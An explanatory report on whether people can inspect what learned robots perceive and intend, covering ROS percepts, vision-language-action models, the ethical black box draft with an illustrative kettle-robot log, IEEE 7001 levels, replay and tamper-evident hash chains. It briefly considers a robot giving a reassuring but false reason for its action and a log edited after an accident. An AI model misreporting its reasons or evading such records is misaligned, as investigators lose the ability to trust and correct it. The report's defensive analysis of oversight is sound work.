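# Transparency of a robot's perception and intended actions as a safety requirement

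## What is there to inspect in a robot?

A robot's transparency is the degree to which people can find out what it has perceived, what it is about to do, and why. For most of the history of robots, few people needed to ask, because a programmer wrote each movement in advance and a fence kept everyone out of reach. Most working robots are still of this kind. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count around 5 million industrial units, built for single repetitive tasks such as spray-painting cars. Newer robots run on learned models, and their makers intend them for homes, hospitals and streets. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, according to Rachman and colleagues, and are projected to ship about 82,000 in 2026.

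Researchers call these newer machines embodied AI, AI that senses the physical world and acts in it through a body such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, add that the machine must work in a closed loop, in which it perceives, reasons, acts and then perceives what its action changed. A preprogrammed arm is a robot but not embodied AI.

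A home robot might carry a kettle of hot water from the stove to the table while a small child stands near its route. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, uses a kettle to show why such a robot is hard to judge from outside. The tilt, flow rate and pouring trajectory are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. To tell the two cases apart before the water lands, an observer has to look at what happened earlier inside the robot.

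### From sensing to movement

A robot's processing begins with raw sensor data, such as pixels, pressures and joint angles. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, the manufacturer's own account, Figure's humanoid has cameras in its head and palms, and fingertip sensors that register forces as small as three grams. A recording of all this data would show an investigator the kitchen and the child roughly as the cameras captured them, but not how the software interpreted the child. It would also omit anything the robot has no sensor for. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of spoiled milk, which a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect before serving it. Similarly, if the robot had no temperature sensor, the recording would contain no direct evidence of how hot the water was.

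The software derives percepts from the raw sensor data. A percept is a conclusion such as "child, 2 metres ahead". The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software, defines standard formats for percepts. Its *ObjectHypothesis* message consists of a class label and a score, which by convention lies between 0 and 1. *Detection3D* adds a three-dimensional box around the object and an identity number, so that a reader can follow one object from message to message. The log from the kitchen might hold "child, 0.83", a box two metres ahead, and the number 17.

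This is useful evidence that the software had registered a child, but it doesn't establish whether a child was really there. Nor does 0.83 mean that the software is right 83 times in a hundred, unless someone has compared its scores with outcomes. Sinha and colleagues count this check, called calibration, among the key challenges for large robot models. The message doesn't include the source images, so anyone who stored only percepts cannot check them against the images. Any class missing from the list counts as having a score of zero. If "child" never appears, a reader of the message alone cannot tell whether the software considered that class and rejected it or was never trained to recognize it. The format does allow several hypotheses about one object, such as a flat box that could be a smartphone on its back or a book on its side, in an example from ROS, but a log that keeps only the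 top hypothesis loses this uncertainty.

The software next combines its data into an estimate of the scene. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, the documentation of a navigation package for ROS, describes a "costmap", a flat grid whose cells count as unknown, free, occupied or close to an obstacle. Unless the developers add something richer, the grid represents a child as a few occupied cells, just as it does a chair. An investigator can learn from a stored grid that the robot left room for an obstacle, but not that the obstacle might run. Nav2 also has a recovery routine that clears the grid when faulty perception has filled it with nonexistent obstacles, so an investigator would want to know about every clearing.

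Nav2 receives the goal as a request to go to a position. A planner computes a path there, and a controller follows it, often by projecting the robot's motion a short way forward and computing a new local path at every update. The goal and path are the robot's intended action, meaning the movement or goal it has selected but not yet carried out. The term does not imply consciousness. From a record of the path, a reader could learn that, at a given moment, the robot was going to pass the child at a distance of 40 centimetres. The record would not explain why that distance was acceptable, and the next update may already have replaced the path. A stored goal is also incomplete, because it includes what someone asked for but not what they took for granted. Sinha and colleagues point out that a person who tells a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia. Similarly,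 a person who asks for the kettle expects that nobody will get scalded.

Motor commands are the last step in the chain. Figure's robot sets targets for its joints 200 times a second, and a lower layer turns these into actuator commands a thousand times a second. That came to 240,000 sets of commands in the four minutes the robot took to unload and reload a dishwasher. These commands are the most exact entries in the chain but among the least informative. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an action-consequence gap, in which the same command can have different physical consequences in different states, so nobody can judge a command on its own.

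Investigators can also inspect the result, whether that is the kettle on the table or a burn on the child. The robot's own record of the result consists of more sensor data and a report of success or failure. A robot that never detected the child may log a success for a trip that ended in an injury, so investigators need evidence from outside the robot to establish what happened. No record at any stage establishes whether the robot could recognise that a legal rule applied to what it was doing, a capacity known as legal awareness.

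### Modular robots and learned policies

These stages are easy to find in a modular robot, where each is a separate program whose outputs an engineer can read. Nav2 is built this way. A behaviour tree, a branching structure of tasks, calls the planner, the controller and the recovery routines as needed. The project's documentation recommends behaviour trees partly because people can understand them and formally verify them. However, *P3Nav* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate by verbal instructions, criticises early modular driving systems for losing information and accumulating errors between modules, and the first end-to-end systems that followed them for lacking interpretability.

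End-to-end systems rely on a learned policy, a trained model that maps what the robot senses to what it does, without hand-written rules for each case. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. In the formal definition in *Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (2026), a model π receives the instruction l, the images Iₜ and the robot's joint state qₜ at time t, and predicts Aₜ, a short run of control signals. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how an encoder extracts features from the images, a backbone (typically a large language model) merges them with the instruction, and a decoder converts the result into control signals. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) identifies the turning point as RT-2, which treated robot actions as tokens, the units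 in which a language model produces text.

For the kettle, this means that pictures and a sentence go in and joint movements come out. The numbers in between may well encode the child, but they include no message labelled "child" and no path on a grid. In Figure's robot, for example, the upper layer interprets the scene and the instruction and passes "latent goals" to the layer below. Figure's *Helix* describes an earlier version, in which the upper layer passed down a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning emerged in training and was never written down. That version did output one readable item, an estimate of the percentage of the task completed. Figure also reports that a single network for balance and coordination replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, which engineers could at least in principle read.

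Developers can choose whether to build in a readable plan, and *RoboInter1.5* (2026) offers three designs. One uses the planner's trained network only to extract better visual features. Another trains reasoning and action jointly in a single model. The third, a modular design, has a separate planner that writes out intermediate steps, as text or as marks on the image, for the executor to follow. A plan can also help the robot without being useful to a reader. In *Coarse-to-Control* (2026), the model drafts a coarse movement and then fills it in, but the draft consists of movement tokens because language leaves out spatial and temporal structure that control requires. Even a readable plan may not determine what the robot does. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) notes that the lower-level policy can usually see the images and the instruction too, and that training does not force it to base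 its actions on the plan.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next if it takes a given action. In the kitchen it might generate the next second of video, with the kettle moving past and the child a step closer, and an inspector could compare this forecast with what happened. Sinha and colleagues describe a family of world-action models that learn to predict both actions and the observations that follow. They also caution that generative world models have trouble predicting situations that were not in their training data. A toddler lunging for a kettle is probably rare in such data.

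### Four meanings of transparency

People who ask for transparency may be asking for any of four things. One is a stored record that someone reads afterwards, such as the ethical black box, a proposed robot counterpart to the aircraft flight data recorder. Another is a live display for people to use while the robot is working. For example, the viewer plug-in in ROS's *vision_msgs_rviz_plugins* draws a box around each detected object, blue for people and orange for cars, and shows the object's score. A parent could notice that the child has no blue box and stop the robot, but only if the parent was watching the screen.

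An explanation gives the reason for a robot's action. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that the user of a care robot should be able to ask it "why did you just do that?" and receive an intelligible reply. The reply is a faithful explanation only if the stated reason is what actually caused the action. "I slowed down for the child" may be reassuring but false. Finally, disclosure gives outsiders information about the robot, as when a manufacturer gives a certification agency its technical details and test results. Winfield lists five audiences (users, certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and wider society) and expects each to need something different. Having one of these kinds of information doesn't guarantee having another; for example, a company can keep excellent records without disclosing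 any of them.

A complete record of a robot's computation can still leave the cause of its behavior unclear. Suppose the maker of the kettle robot logged every pixel, every number inside the network and every command. The log would be huge, since the lowest layer of Figure's robot alone has 10 million parameters and runs a thousand times a second, which implies roughly ten billion multiplications per second. The bigger problem is that an investigator could replay the whole episode and still not know whether the robot slowed down because of the child or because of the edge of a rug, since both are in the replay. To find out, she would have to change something, for example erase the child from the images, run the network again and see whether the robot still slows. She would need the model as well as the log to run this experiment.

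The numbers inside the network need similar work before anyone can learn from them. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) estimates the action implied by a middle layer's state by passing that state through the model's own output stage. Sinha and colleagues say research of this general kind, which tries to link a model's internal activity to its behaviour, is still nascent in robotics. Feng and colleagues propose measuring interpretability by how far people can trace an action back to the inputs, and a bigger log does not by itself make actions easier to trace.

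### The claim and its rival

This report examines the claim that a robot should not work among people if nobody can inspect its perception and intentions. Winfield made a version of this claim in 2017, arguing that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, and that operating one without something like a flight recorder should be illegal.

Some hazards involve too little force for any force limit to prevent them. Handing peanuts to someone with an allergy, or an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, takes a gentle and accurate movement, and Sinha and colleagues argue that such dangers are hard to infer from geometry alone. Hot water also scalds with almost no force. Avoiding these hazards depends on how the robot interprets the scene. Tests of behaviour don't establish this, because a robot may do the correct thing for the wrong internal reasons.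 If the child in every trial happened to stand on a bright mat, a robot that avoided bright mats rather than children would pass. Tests can also miss rare errors. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Sinha and colleagues note that staging dangerous situations in the real world to find such mistakes is itself unsafe.

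Barez draws a different lesson from the kettle example, which is that safety should be separate from the AI model's decisions. On this view, robots need zones around people that their arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. These protections can be put in place before anyone understands the model. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, already tabulates the force, pressure and energy that a human body can tolerate. For humanoids, a report on future standards by IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, identifies stability as the area where metrics and safety validation are most urgent. A humanoid that topples onto a child does harm even if it perceived the child correctly. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, accept that a physical body makes transparency about planned actions more important, but they also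 recommend mandatory testing and certification. Testers can check behaviour without inspecting the model's internals. For example, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports, from the developer's own trials, that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

Supporters of this view can add that inspection may mislead. *STAGE* (2026) offers a readable check on whether a robot's action matches its instruction, but warns that the check can create false confidence, because a robot that passes may still act unsafely after a perception error or a failure in low-level control.

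The kettle example raises problems for both sides. A zone around a person protects her only if something detects her, so the physical limit depends on the robot's perception unless a simpler, separate sensor detects her. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load, and a walking robot with a full kettle is doing both. The demand for inspection assumes that the robot contains something readable and that it corresponds to what drives the movement. Neither is certain in a machine whose layers pass vectors to one another. A strict inspection rule might well keep such machines out of the kitchen but allow a modular robot that represents the child as just a few occupied cells in a grid.

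## What should a robot record, and in what form?

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent device for robots that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal status. They argued that this record is essential for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident and who is accountable. They also predicted that the public is unlikely to trust robots without the device. About two years later, in the UWE Bristol post *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield repeated his view that the law should require the device on every robot.

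*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) calls the recorder an "ethical black box" because it would be unethical not to have one, and illustrates the argument with an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot wanders about without calling for help. If the robot has no recorder, her family depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. If it has one, investigators can read the previous 24 hours of data, which show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that relays data from sensors around the flat. The robot's own sensors were also producing errors, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant. Less evidence supports the prediction about public trust, since later trials of the recorder studied how investigators used the log and not what the public thought.

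A robot's recorder could use the same basic design as an aircraft's flight recorder, which stores time-stamped data in a rugged unit and overwrites the oldest data when it runs out of room. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The contents of a flight recorder are harder to copy. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, but many of these are single numbers with a settled meaning, such as an altitude or the position of a control surface. Much of a home robot's evidence is video, and the numbers its software computes from the video may have no settled meaning. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected a recorder to store the internal states of an "ethical governor", a component that checks a robot's actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot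 made a wrong decision. This is plausible if somebody wrote the rules, but less so if the robot uses a learned policy.

### The 2022 draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a data format. The recorder keeps three types of record, each with a date, a time and a checksum (a short code computed from the record, which reveals copying errors). One meta data record (MD) identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. One "data data" record (DD) gives the number of records stored and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest are robot data records (RD), which hold what the robot sensed, did and decided. Each recorder has room for a fixed number of RDs, n. Once full, it overwrites the oldest RD with each new one, so it keeps the latest n.

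Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. The draft also expresses the hope that a robot could use the log to answer "why did you just do that?", but notes that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

An RD record is made up of fields, each starting with a four-letter label. They can include the value the controller demanded of each actuator (actD) and the value the actuator reached (actV). Other fields take battery level, touch, infrared, temperature and motion readings, sound clips, camera frames, users' commands, and a decision code with a reason (decC). All of these are optional. The draft requires only the record's size, the date and time, the time on the robot's own clock and the checksum, so a recorder could comply while storing nothing about what the robot sensed or did.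 The draft also has no dedicated field for a percept or a planned path. A manufacturer could put them in the field reserved for its own use (sysX), but investigators would then need that manufacturer's key to read them. They would also need a key to the decision codes, whose meanings the draft leaves to the manufacturer or operator.

For the robot that carries hot water past a child, a short log in this format might look like this. Actuator 1 is the drive, with speeds in centimetres per second, and the temperature sensor is in the gripper. The letters n and x stand in for sizes, storage positions and checksums, and "\0" marks the end of a piece of text.

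```
MD  recS 010:nnnnnnnn  ebbD 2026:10:05  ebbT 17:41:58:000
    botN KettleBot\0  botV 3\0  botS 0017\0
    botM Example Robotics\0  resP A Jones +44 117 496 0000\0
    ebbN DemoEBB v1.0\0  chkS xxxxxxxx

DD  recS 010:nnnnnnnn  ebbD 2026:10:05  ebbT 17:42:06:000
    ebbN 0000000005  ebbX nnnnnnnnnnnnnnnn
    ebD1 2026:10:05  ebT1 17:42:00:000
    ebDM 2026:10:05  ebTM 17:42:06:000  chkS xxxxxxxx

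RD  recS 006:nnnnnnnn  ebbD 2026:10:05  ebbT 17:42:00:000
    botT 17:42:00:180  txtC take the kettle to the table\0
    chkS xxxxxxxx

RD  recS 010:nnnnnnnn  ebbD 2026:10:05  ebbT 17:42:02:000
    botT 17:42:02:180  batL 212  actD 001:+0050.00
    actV 001:+0049.80  tmpV 01:+0094
    decC 0001:route clear\0  chkS xxxxxxxx

RD  recS 010:nnnnnnnn  ebbD 2026:10:05  ebbT 17:42:04:000
    botT 17:42:04:180  batL 212  actD 001:+0020.00
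    actV 001:+0038.50  tmpV 01:+0094
    decC 0007:person ahead\0  chkS xxxxxxxx

RD  recS 006:nnnnnnnn  ebbD 2026:10:05  ebbT 17:42:05:000
    botT 17:42:05:180  camF 01:00307200:[image data]
    chkS xxxxxxxx

RD  recS 010:nnnnnnnn  ebbD 2026:10:05  ebbT 17:42:06:000
    botT 17:42:06:180  batL 211  actD 001:+0000.00
    actV 001:+0000.00  tmpV 01:+0093
    decC 0002:person within 1 m\0  chkS xxxxxxxx
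```

The log shows that the robot set off at half a metre a second with water at about 94 degrees, slowed for a person and stopped. At 17:42:04 the commanded speed was 20 centimetres a second but the robot was still moving at 38.5, a lag that an investigator would want to know about. The log doesn't show when the software first detected the person. That could have been at any point in the previous two seconds, during which the robot travelled up to a metre. The only camera frame was taken a second after the decision to slow down, so there is no image of what the software was reacting to.

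These gaps follow from the draft's suggested timing. Motors and short-range sensors are recorded once every two seconds, and the camera saves one frame every ten seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. Figure's humanoid sets new joint targets 200 times a second, so a recorder with this timing would miss 399 of every 400 targets. The format allows faster recording, since its time stamps are precise to the millisecond.

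### Trials on real robots

Winfield wrote the first version of the recorder himself, in Python, for a small two-wheeled robot called the e-puck. It logged two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery and a decision code, but he left out the camera and accelerometer for the time being (*Back to Robot Coding part 2*, Robohub, 2021). The team built another recorder for a robot called MIRO, according to Winfield's *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). He calls the draft incomplete and invites comments.

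The team then staged accidents as part of a project called RoboTIPS. In April 2022 volunteers in Bristol acted out a version of Rose's fall around a Pepper humanoid, and two colleagues from Oxford who did not know the story investigated. Winfield reports that they correctly deduced the robot's role from the log and from sometimes unreliable witnesses. The project's news page, RoboTIPS (2025), reports the same success in July 2022 with two new investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. In June 2023 investigators also worked out why a girl's toy robot dog had begun to misbehave, in a staged story involving a software virus.

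The fullest account is *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), which describes a trial in February 2024. In the trial, a warehouse worker, "Paul", wears a powered suit on his arms. He scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later a box drops on Paul's face when the suit stops responding. The recorder was meant to log 12 values once a second: six from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. During the trial, a fault kept the muscle-sensor data from reaching the recorder.

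The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement by the suit at the time, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in that. They were highly confident that the second accident involved a loss of power, because every value in the log went to zero when Paul fell. The paper calls this evidence "clear and unambiguous", yet it also recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is switched on and working, since a row of zeros could equally come from a fault in the recorder. That recommendation seems right, and it weakens the claim that the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and asked for a way to plot it or play it back. In hindsight, they would have read the log before interviewing witnesses, although they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because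 they record only part of what happened.

These trials are good evidence that a simple log helps people investigate a simple machine, but weaker evidence for any broader claim. The team that designed the recorder also wrote the accident scenarios, and no second group investigated the same case without the log. Pepper ran a predefined behaviour, and the published accounts mention no trial on a learned policy that turns images into movement.

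There is little public evidence that manufacturers have adopted the format. The closest it has come to commercial use is the 2024 trial, which the exoskeleton's maker, Tribonix, helped to run. The project also presented the draft to British policy makers and robotics experts, according to Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute. The project's own news, which runs to March 2025, lists a conference poster and a finalist place for a research award, but no company that has adopted the recorder. Later that year, Perlo and colleagues were still recommending that future standards require black boxes covering the minutes before an accident.

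### Scoring transparency with IEEE 7001

The draft format covers one device for one purpose. The engineering standard IEEE 7001 instead grades how transparent a robot or other autonomous system is to each group of people who might need information about it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. The final standard followed in 2022. It has the same five audiences that Winfield listed in 2017, but now names bystanders alongside the wider public.

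For each audience, the scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5. Each level is defined by a property that an assessor can find present or absent. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed robot of the time could easily offer, and deliberately put some higher levels beyond existing technology. Their abbreviated levels for accident investigators are cumulative, so a robot at one level must also meet all the lower ones.

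| Level | What accident investigators must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that captures the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

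In a worked example, an invented company called nextVac is planning a cleaning robot for hospitals. It chooses level 3 for accident investigators, so the robot will log its high-level decisions. The company considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. For bystanders it chooses levels 1 and 2. To reach level 1, the robot will be recognisable as a machine and will use lights and sounds to show what it is doing. To reach level 2, it will have visible cues to where its sensors are, and the company will publish what data it stores and why.

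Neither of nextVac's reasons for stopping at level 3 would apply to a kettle robot with a learned policy and a long list of chores. The sample log above includes reasons, so it might reach level 4 if an assessor accepted a draft as a standard. But the assessor would check only that a reason is recorded, not that it is faithful. Level 1 is harder to meet than it looks, because one frame every ten seconds is barely a playback of the surroundings. The robot could also meet both of nextVac's levels for bystanders and still give a small child no idea where the kettle was going.

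The standard also sets a low bar for compliance, since a robot only has to reach level 1 for any one audience. For users, level 1 is a manual, so a robot with a manual and no recorder would comply. The drafters warn that simply claiming compliance would be misleading. They also leave open whether a deep neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand its overall behavior.

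### Why a robot can't record everything

Engineers who debug robots would like to keep as much as possible. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) asks for recordings of the sensors, ideally lossless, together with the robot's behaviour state, parameters and controller variables over time. The cameras alone make this impractical for a robot that works all day. For four colour cameras at 1080p resolution, uncompressed:

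1920 × 1080 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 frames a second × 4 cameras = 746,496,000 bytes a second

That is about 746 MB a second, or 2.7 TB an hour. To match the 25 hours of a flight recorder, the robot would need to store about 67 TB, and to record it while walking. The 2025 survey *Multimodal Data Storage and Retrieval for Embodied AI* identifies the core data problem for industrial robots as processing synchronised streams for immediate action while archiving them for later. The draft standard's suggested timing avoids this problem by discarding almost all the data. One frame every ten seconds, at the 307,200 bytes in the draft's example, comes to 2.7 GB a day, or twice that in the hexadecimal text the draft specifies.

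Compressing the video is the obvious first step. If a codec reduced each camera to 8 megabits a second, four cameras would produce 14.4 GB an hour. But the codec would discard detail that a human viewer is unlikely to miss, such as faint texture, and some of that detail may have mattered to the network. A person could still recognise the child in the compressed video, but a replay might produce a different movement because the model originally received different pixels. Developers could avoid this mismatch by giving the model the compressed frames in the first place, though this would add some delay and reduce image quality. Lossless compression would keep every pixel but save much less space.

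An event trigger keeps data only when the robot detects something notable, such as a collision or an emergency stop. A scald would not set off the trigger if the robot never detected the child. Similarly, Rose's robot had no log entry for her fall, because the faults that stopped it from raising the alarm also stopped it from detecting the fall. Triggers can also fail to capture near misses, which investigators would like to learn from before anyone gets hurt.

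A rolling buffer keeps everything for a fixed period and then overwrites it. It doesn't rely on the robot to detect an accident, but it loses any cause older than that period. Thirty seconds of perfect video would have shown Rose's robot wandering around the flat, but not the cleaner with the disinfectant or the earlier connection failures. Someone also has to stop the overwriting. Rose lay on the floor for some time before a neighbour arrived, and by then a short buffer would have replaced the fall with footage of an empty living room.

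Storing percepts instead of pixels saves the most space. If each detected object took 200 bytes, recording twenty objects 30 times a second would take 120 kB a second, about 6,000 times less than the raw video. But without the images, nobody can check the percepts for errors or missed objects, so a percept log is least useful for investigating accidents caused by a perception error. An end-to-end policy may not produce any percepts to store.

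Since each method loses different evidence, a recorder could combine them. A day of percepts, a day of compressed video and the last 30 seconds of raw video would take up about 380 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive, although privacy rules may require shorter retention periods. A trigger or a button could protect the raw video from being overwritten. The recorder would still lose the raw video of any accident not detected within 30 seconds.

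### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, an investigator runs the robot's model again on the same inputs and checks that the same movement comes out. Besides the instruction l, images Iₜ and joint state qₜ from the earlier definition of a vision-language-action model, three more quantities affect the control signals Aₜ:

Aₜ = π_θ(l, Iₜ, qₜ, mₜ, εₜ)

Here θ is the model's trained weights, mₜ is anything the model carries over from earlier steps, and εₜ is the random numbers it draws. The investigator needs all of these, along with the software that ran the model.

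The weights identify the version of the model. The draft standard has an optional field for the robot's version but none for the model's, and the two may not match after an update. Eide and Holt (2026) point out in *ARC*, a company preprint without peer review, that a robot that learns on site may be substantively different a few months after its assessment. If only the manufacturer changes the model, the log can store an identifier for each version, provided the manufacturer keeps the old files. If the robot learns on site, the recorder must save the weights themselves or every update to them.

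Randomness matters because some policies start from random noise and refine it into a movement, so the same image can lead to different paths. Instead of storing every random number, a recorder can store the seed, the starting value from which the software generates the whole sequence, as long as the replay draws the numbers in the same order. Other kinds of chance are harder to capture, such as which of two programs finished first or the order in which a parallel chip added numbers. Winfield and Jirotka's paper cites FlashBox, a 2009 system for logging non-deterministic events in small embedded computers.

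Clocks also need to agree. In the sample log, the robot's clock is 180 milliseconds ahead of the recorder's, long enough for the robot to travel 9 centimetres at half a metre a second. The draft requires the botT field so that a reader can detect such differences. If the camera and joint clocks differed by as much, a replay based on time stamps could combine an image with joint angles that the model never received together. Numbering every image and joint reading and logging which ones went into each decision would be safer. A reader also has to know which robot body the readings came from. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) argues that a usable record describes the robot, the scene and the task as well as the execution.

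A successful replay is evidence that the log contains what determined the movement. An investigator can also use replay to run the earlier experiment of erasing the child from the images, but this is only straightforward for one decision at a time. If the model speeds up once the child is gone, the next recorded image no longer fits, because it was taken by a robot that had slowed down. To continue, the investigator would need a simulator or a world model to generate the missing images, and would have to allow for its errors.

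### Detecting later edits

Someone with access to a log may want to change it. A manufacturer might replace "route clear" at 17:42:02 with "person ahead", so that the robot appears to have reacted two seconds earlier. The draft standard's checksum would not prevent this, because it is a non-cryptographic code designed to catch accidental errors, and anyone who edits a record can compute a new one. The draft is also inconsistent about the checksum's length. It specifies a 64-bit code, which takes 16 hexadecimal characters, but allows 8 characters in some places and 4 in another.

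A chain of cryptographic hashes is much stronger. A cryptographic hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. The recorder computes a fingerprint for each record rᵢ together with the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. "Route clear" is in the second RD record, so changing it changes h₂, which changes h₃, and so on to the end of the log. An investigator who recomputes the chain will find that the stored fingerprints no longer match the recomputed ones.

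An editor who controls the whole log could also recompute the later fingerprints. To prevent this, the recorder must send its latest fingerprint at regular intervals to someone the editor does not control, such as an insurer or a regulator. These copies also reveal whether anyone has deleted records from the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. When a recorder with a rolling buffer overwrites its oldest record, it must keep that record's fingerprint, or nobody can verify the first link in the remaining chain.

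The chain only protects records after the recorder has received them. If the software missed the child and wrote "route clear", the chain will preserve that mistake as securely as a correct entry. It also can't reveal an event that the robot never sent to the recorder, although a regular heartbeat signal would expose periods of complete silence. Eide and Holt, who propose anchoring robots' assessment records on a blockchain, similarly concede that a hash is evidence that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but doesn't establish that the test behind the record was valid. An investigator who doubts "route clear" needs the camera image from 17:42:02, but the first frame in the sample log comes three seconds later.

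## Can people read what a learned robot is about to do, and why?

An investigator reads the kettle robot's log after the accident. To prevent the accident, a person or a monitoring program would have to read the robot's intended action early enough to stop it. At half a metre a second, the robot moves 50 centimetres during one second of warning.

### Reading the next movement

A modular planner allows a display to show the robot's movement furthest ahead, because its path runs all the way to the goal. On a four-metre trip to the table, a display could show the next eight seconds of movement. The display can be wrong if the robot drifts off the path, for example because a wheel slips, or if the planner replaces the path, which is most likely when somebody steps in the way. Engineers can measure drift by comparing the stored path with the robot's actual position, but the result may not hold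 on another floor. Tests in an empty corridor don't include replanning around people.

Many vision-language-action models compute no such path, but they output a short batch of movements at once, called an action chunk. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that outputs ten movements per batch. Each movement is seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Seventy numbers mean little to a person, but a program can add up the changes and draw the line the hand will follow. If the arm makes 20 of these movements a second, the line covers half a second, which is enough time for software to stop the arm but not for a parent to do so.

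Driving models look further ahead. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) describes one that writes an explanation of about 100 words and then predicts the car's positions over the next four seconds. But writing takes time, and the paper reports a delay of 1.57 seconds for its own model and 1.31 to 9.31 seconds for versions of another model, AutoVLA. A four-second plan that took 9.31 seconds to compute would be out of date before anyone saw it.

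Since the robot carries out the batch directly, the error that matters to an observer comes mostly from physics, such as a slipping grip or an unexpected contact. Published error figures usually measure something else. The standard measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted positions and those in a recorded drive by an expert. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 14.83 metres at 2.5 seconds for NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5, in a simulation where the car's earlier choices affect what it sees next. A car that stopped early out of caution would score badly on this measure even if it did exactly what its plan showed. Because Alpamayo's plans depend partly on random noise, a display has to show the plan that the car will use, not a fresh sample.

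With a world model, software could check the forecast outcome of a movement against a safety or legal rule before the robot moves. Developers can extend the forecast indefinitely by feeding each predicted image back into the model, but errors accumulate, and the useful range depends on the scene. An error averaged over the whole image would be misleading, because a child's hand might fill only 10,000 of the 2 million pixels in a 1080p frame, and a forecast that left out the hand could still be right about 99.5% of the image. Measuring the distance between the hand's predicted and actual positions would be better.

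Developers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They record the numbers h in one layer of the network at thousands of moments and label each moment with what happened next, for instance whether the robot turned left within two seconds. Then they fit weights w and an offset b in

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probe's estimate that the robot is about to turn left. How far ahead a probe can see depends on the label that its developers chose and on whether the network has already settled on a movement by then.

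*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could decode grounding, the link between an instruction and the things it refers to, with over 99% accuracy. But it concludes that the models' failures arise later, in the part of the network that produces actions. A probe could therefore correctly detect "child" in a robot's network even if the robot takes no account of the child when it acts.

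What developers can read from a model also depends on which input positions they examine. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), Grant and colleagues studied five models and found that averaging the activity over all input positions destroyed information that the action depended on. The averages still scored well on reconstruction quality, so a developer who relied on that score would not have noticed the loss.

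### Looking for concepts inside the network

A probe only finds concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to read concepts directly from a model's weights, without collecting any new data. They focused on the feedforward block found in each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

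FFN(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the model learned in training, and aᵢ(x) is how strongly the current input x activates it. These lists have the same format as the model's final output, so a researcher can work out which words each list would make more likely. If "slow" and several related words rank near the top, the list probably relates to slowness.

The team sampled ten lists of words and word fragments from each layer of π0, a robot model, and counted a list as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 entries followed a pattern. They found interpretable lists about as often in π0 as in the vision-language model it was built from, even though π0 outputs only movements. Training on robot data had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the units for actions.

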